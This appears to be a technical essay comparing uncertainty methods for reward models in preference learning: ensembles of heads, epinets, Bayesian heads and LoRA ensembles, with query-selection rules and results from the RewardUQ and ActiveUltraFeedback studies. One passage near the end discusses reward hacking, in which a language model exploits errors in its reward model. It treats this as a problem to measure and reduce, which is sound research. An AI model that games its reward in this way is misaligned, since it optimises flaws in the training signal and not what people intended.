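None of these measures scores joint predictions. The intervals also leave out the correlation between the two rewards. In the earlier example, the two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. With β = 2, the value used for the ensemble of heads, the intervals overlap unless the average rewards differ by more than 4. But the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.32, so a lead of 1 point is more than three standard deviations from zero. The ranking score would still class that lead as an unconfident prediction. An epinet whose rewards were strongly correlated could therefore rank poorly even if its uncertainty about comparisons was accurate.

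The Bayesian head used a β of 0.5 and the ensemble of heads used 2, so the scores reflect these multipliers as well as the methods' uncertainty estimates.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make a similar simplification in a method for tuning language models, which assumes that errors in the rewards of different responses are independent. They trained ten identically configured reward models on the same data and found that scores for the same response varied widely. Some of that variation may come from the arbitrary offsets that cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the method assumes independent errors, it would treat a shared offset as a risk, even though moving probability from one response to another changes the expected reward only through the difference between their rewards.

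### The backbone mattered more than the method

No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers conclude that model size and initialization had the largest effects, although the gains from size diminished. They attribute the diminishing gains to overconfidence in larger models, whose predictions were further from 0.5 than those of smaller models.

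All four methods had similar calibration errors on two representative Qwen 3 backbones, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The errors were below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. The bound error of the ensemble of heads rose sharply on the largest backbone.

Initialization mattered most for the two methods with frozen backbones. On the general Qwen 3 models, they ranked below the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the backbone's features, but starting from a Skywork reward model helped them considerably. The researchers argue that most earlier studies would have done better with a backbone already tuned for reward modelling.

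This is good practical advice, but the result is not only about uncertainty, because the Skywork backbones also made the predictions more accurate, which by itself raises the ranking score. These backbones had already been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains. When a developer starts from one, the heads' disagreement reflects only the uncertainty that remains given the backbone's features, not doubt about whether the earlier training produced the right features.

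The study deliberately does not test how well the estimates choose queries or guide the tuning of a language model. Such tests could give a different ranking. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried a Skywork reward model as the judge in early experiments. That model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the judge eventually chosen, but using its rewards as labels made the fine-tuned language models significantly worse.

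### Choosing queries while the language model learns

Liu and colleagues tested query selection on a summarization task with language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their ENN was an ensemble of heads on a frozen transformer, with the usual penalty for moving away from the random starting weights. A separate reward model supplied the choices between responses, and the language model learned from them through DPO or one of two similar methods.

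Their selection rule draws one head at random and picks the response that scores highest under that head. It pairs that response with the one for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities vary most. The heads also label some extra pairs, which the language model trains on as if a rater had judged them.

With DPO, the method needed a fifth to a half as many queries as an online method that chose its pairs passively. This reduction is smaller than the tenfold one in the 2026 experiment, but the baseline here already updated the language model as choices arrived. The comparison is therefore closer to the 2026 study's final step, from online RLHF to information-directed exploration, though the tasks and models differ too much to compare the figures directly.

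In an ablation on the smallest model, replacing passive selection with the ENN-based rule improved the win rate, and adding the extra pairs labelled by the heads improved it again. Liu and colleagues also compared two agents that trained an ensemble of heads and used it to pick the best of several responses at test time. The agent that also used its heads to choose queries did better. This comparison rules out the possibility that the ensemble helps only by making better predictions. The 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues did not include it.

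The ablation doesn't prove that disagreement between the heads caused the gain. The ENN-based rule selects for high-reward responses, which a single head could also find, while the passive rule draws responses at random. To separate the two explanations, the ablation would need a third agent that chose queries using a point estimate.

The study also compared double Thompson sampling with two other rules that use the same ENN. One, like infomax, chose the pair on which the heads disagreed most, but it measured the variance of the reward difference instead of the choice probability. The other was the researchers' own rule. Double Thompson sampling showed raters the best responses, which matters in a live service where users see every response. However, it did worst at training the language model, and the researchers' own rule did best. The researchers explain that two similarly good responses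 give the language model a weak training signal. This supports the previous section's explanation for why infomax did well in 2026.

The variance of the reward difference can be a poor guide to which label is useful. Suppose half the heads put one response ahead by 4 points and half put it ahead by 8. The variance is 4, but the heads nearly agree on the probability that this response is chosen, which is 0.98 for one half and almost 1 for the other. For another pair, half the heads put the first response ahead by 0.5 points and half put the second ahead by 0.5. The variance is only 0.25, but the probabilities that the first response is chosen are 0.62 and 0.38. The pure-disagreement rule would pick the first pair, whereas infomax would pick the second. The pure-disagreement rule might therefore have done better with the infomax formula.

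The simulated rater in these tests always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, as the judge. The results varied more, and their method still performed best, but the order of the two rival methods for choosing queries reversed. APL, which does not train a separate ENN, now performed worse than passive selection, and XPO, which adds an optimism term to the DPO loss, performed better than passive selection. A ranking obtained with one simulator may therefore not hold with another, or with people.

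### Large quality gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*

The *ActiveUltraFeedback* researchers built their ENN with the *RewardUQ* software, on a Skywork backbone with 4 billion parameters. The two teams overlap, so the studies are not fully independent of each other. Besides training a reward model on each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on it with DPO, and they tested more rules than the three described earlier. The table gives the gains over the starting models:

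| Rule | Uses the ENN | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | no | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | yes | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | yes | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | yes | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | yes | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | no | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. The study introduces both rules. DeltaQwen always labels the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without using a judge.

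For the language model, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs, while the rules that selected pairs with a large gap in quality did far better. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 queries produced better language models than 60,000 random ones. But DeltaQwen, which uses no ENN or labels, did best with DPO, so the quality gap explains more of this result than uncertainty does. DeltaQwen's advantage disappeared with two other training methods.

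The comparison does not isolate the value of the uncertainty estimates. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest value of

r − r′ + β(u + u′).

Setting β to 0 would give a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average rewards. Comparing against that rule would show how much the uncertainty terms contribute, but the researchers do not include it. They also leave other uncertainty estimates and ensemble sizes to future work.

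The reward-model gains look less certain in repeated runs. Over five random seeds, DeltaUCB's gain averaged 0.282 (standard deviation 0.011), compared with 0.339 in the main table. Double reversed Thompson sampling averaged 0.277. Both are almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the main table. The repeated runs may have used different settings, since the researchers tuned each rule separately for the two purposes. The language model's gains held up much better, at 0.101 and 0.114.

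Double Thompson sampling was also at a disadvantage, because the program draws each response's reward separately from that response's own interval instead of scoring every response with one head. In the earlier example, half the heads score two responses 6 and 5, and half score them 1 and 0. Intervals extending one standard deviation either side of the average run from 1 to 6 and from 0 to 5. Independent draws from them put the second response ahead 32% of the time, although every head scores the first one higher. The penalty that centres rewards around zero should reduce such shared offsets, but independent draws would still lose other correlations.

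### A test at equal cost

As the earlier parameter counts show, heads that share a backbone are already so small that replacing them with an epinet saves little.

Suppose an uncertainty method can add 1% to the parameters of a nine-billion-parameter backbone, or 90 million parameters. That is enough for about 250 heads with 50 hidden units, each with a prior network of the same size, or for an epinet with a hidden layer of about 12,000 units. In the 2024 experiment, the gains from more heads levelled off at around ten. Either method would therefore have enough parameters, and would add little to the compute needed to run the backbone. The remaining question is whether an epinet gives better estimates than the heads when both are trained on the same labels.

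A fair test would give every method the same backbone, inputs, labels and tuning budget, and would compare:

- a single head with as many parameters as the largest alternative;
- ensembles of heads with prior networks, with and without bootstrapping;
- epinets with and without bootstrapping;
- a Bayesian linear head;
- a LoRA ensemble, as a more expensive reference.

The first part of the test would score joint predictions on queries that several raters had answered. The second would use each method to choose queries under the same selection rule, and count the labels needed to reach a given win rate. This second part should include, as baselines, random pairs and a rule that picks responses with distant embeddings, so that the benefits of variety aren't attributed to uncertainty. The simulator that supplied the labels should not also judge the final responses.

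The test would also need many repetitions. The reward-model scores in *ActiveUltraFeedback* had standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.025 across seeds. If the standard deviation were 0.02, each method would need 32 runs to detect a difference of 0.01 between two methods at two standard errors.

An epinet could still save a lot of computation compared with a LoRA ensemble. Eight LoRA particles need eight passes through the backbone, while an epinet that received features from several layers would need one. But ordinary heads could receive the same features, so the test should give them to both the epinet and the heads.

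### Errors that the heads share

A simple bound shows how far a shared backbone limits the disagreement between heads. For two linear heads with weights w₁ and w₂, the disagreement about the reward difference is at most

‖w₁ − w₂‖ × ‖e − e′‖,

where e and e′ are the two embeddings and the bars denote length. If the weights are 5 apart and the embeddings 0.01 apart, the heads can disagree by at most 0.05 points of reward. This changes the choice probability by little more than 0.01, however few labels the model has seen.

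The heads can also all prefer the wrong response even when the backbone clearly separates the two responses. Suppose the embedding records a response's length but not its accuracy, and the longer response in the training data is usually the accurate one. Every head will learn to prefer longer responses, so the heads will agree on a long, wrong response over a short, correct one. If the embedding also recorded accuracy, some heads could rely more on accuracy and others on length, and their disagreement would reveal the problem.

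Separately trained reward models have more freedom to differ than heads on one backbone, but they too can share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of such models reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in its reward model. An ensemble of heads on one backbone is therefore unlikely to eliminate it.

*RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen backbone did worse than the others when they started from a general language model, which fits the idea that unsuitable features limit the heads. This newer evidence is less direct because adapting the backbone can improve accuracy as well as uncertainty. A direct test would measure how often all the heads are confidently wrong about the same query, and compare that with the rate for LoRA particles of equal accuracy.

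### When a ranking of pairs is enough

Query selection may not need to capture all of the uncertainty, since infomax uses only the ranking of pairs. If an ensemble's variance for every pair's choice probability were a tenth of the true variance, infomax would choose the same queries.

An underestimate of the spread in rewards is less harmless, because the Bradley-Terry formula is curved. Suppose that half the heads put the first response of pair A ahead by 2 points and half put it behind by 2. For pair B, half the heads give the first response a lead of 6 points and half put it behind by 2. The table shows the variance of the choice probability with these rewards, and after shrinking the heads' differences from their average to a quarter:

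| Pair | Full spread | A quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.193 | 0.012 |

Infomax picks pair B with the full spread and pair A with the reduced spread. The change is small, since both pairs have high variance, but even a uniform error can affect the choice.

Shared errors are a larger problem for this argument, because they put pairs that should be queried at the bottom of the ranking. If the heads agree that a long, wrong answer is better than a short, correct one, infomax is unlikely to query that pair, so the reward model doesn't receive the label that would expose its mistake. Choosing some queries at random would help find such cases.

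With a frozen backbone, missing some of these queries does limited harm. If two responses have the same embedding, no label can make the heads score them differently, so infomax is right to choose other queries. When the backbone is also trained, as in the 2026 experiment, the same label could change the backbone's features and give the responses different embeddings. Because the heads agree, infomax then skips a label that the reward model could have learned from.
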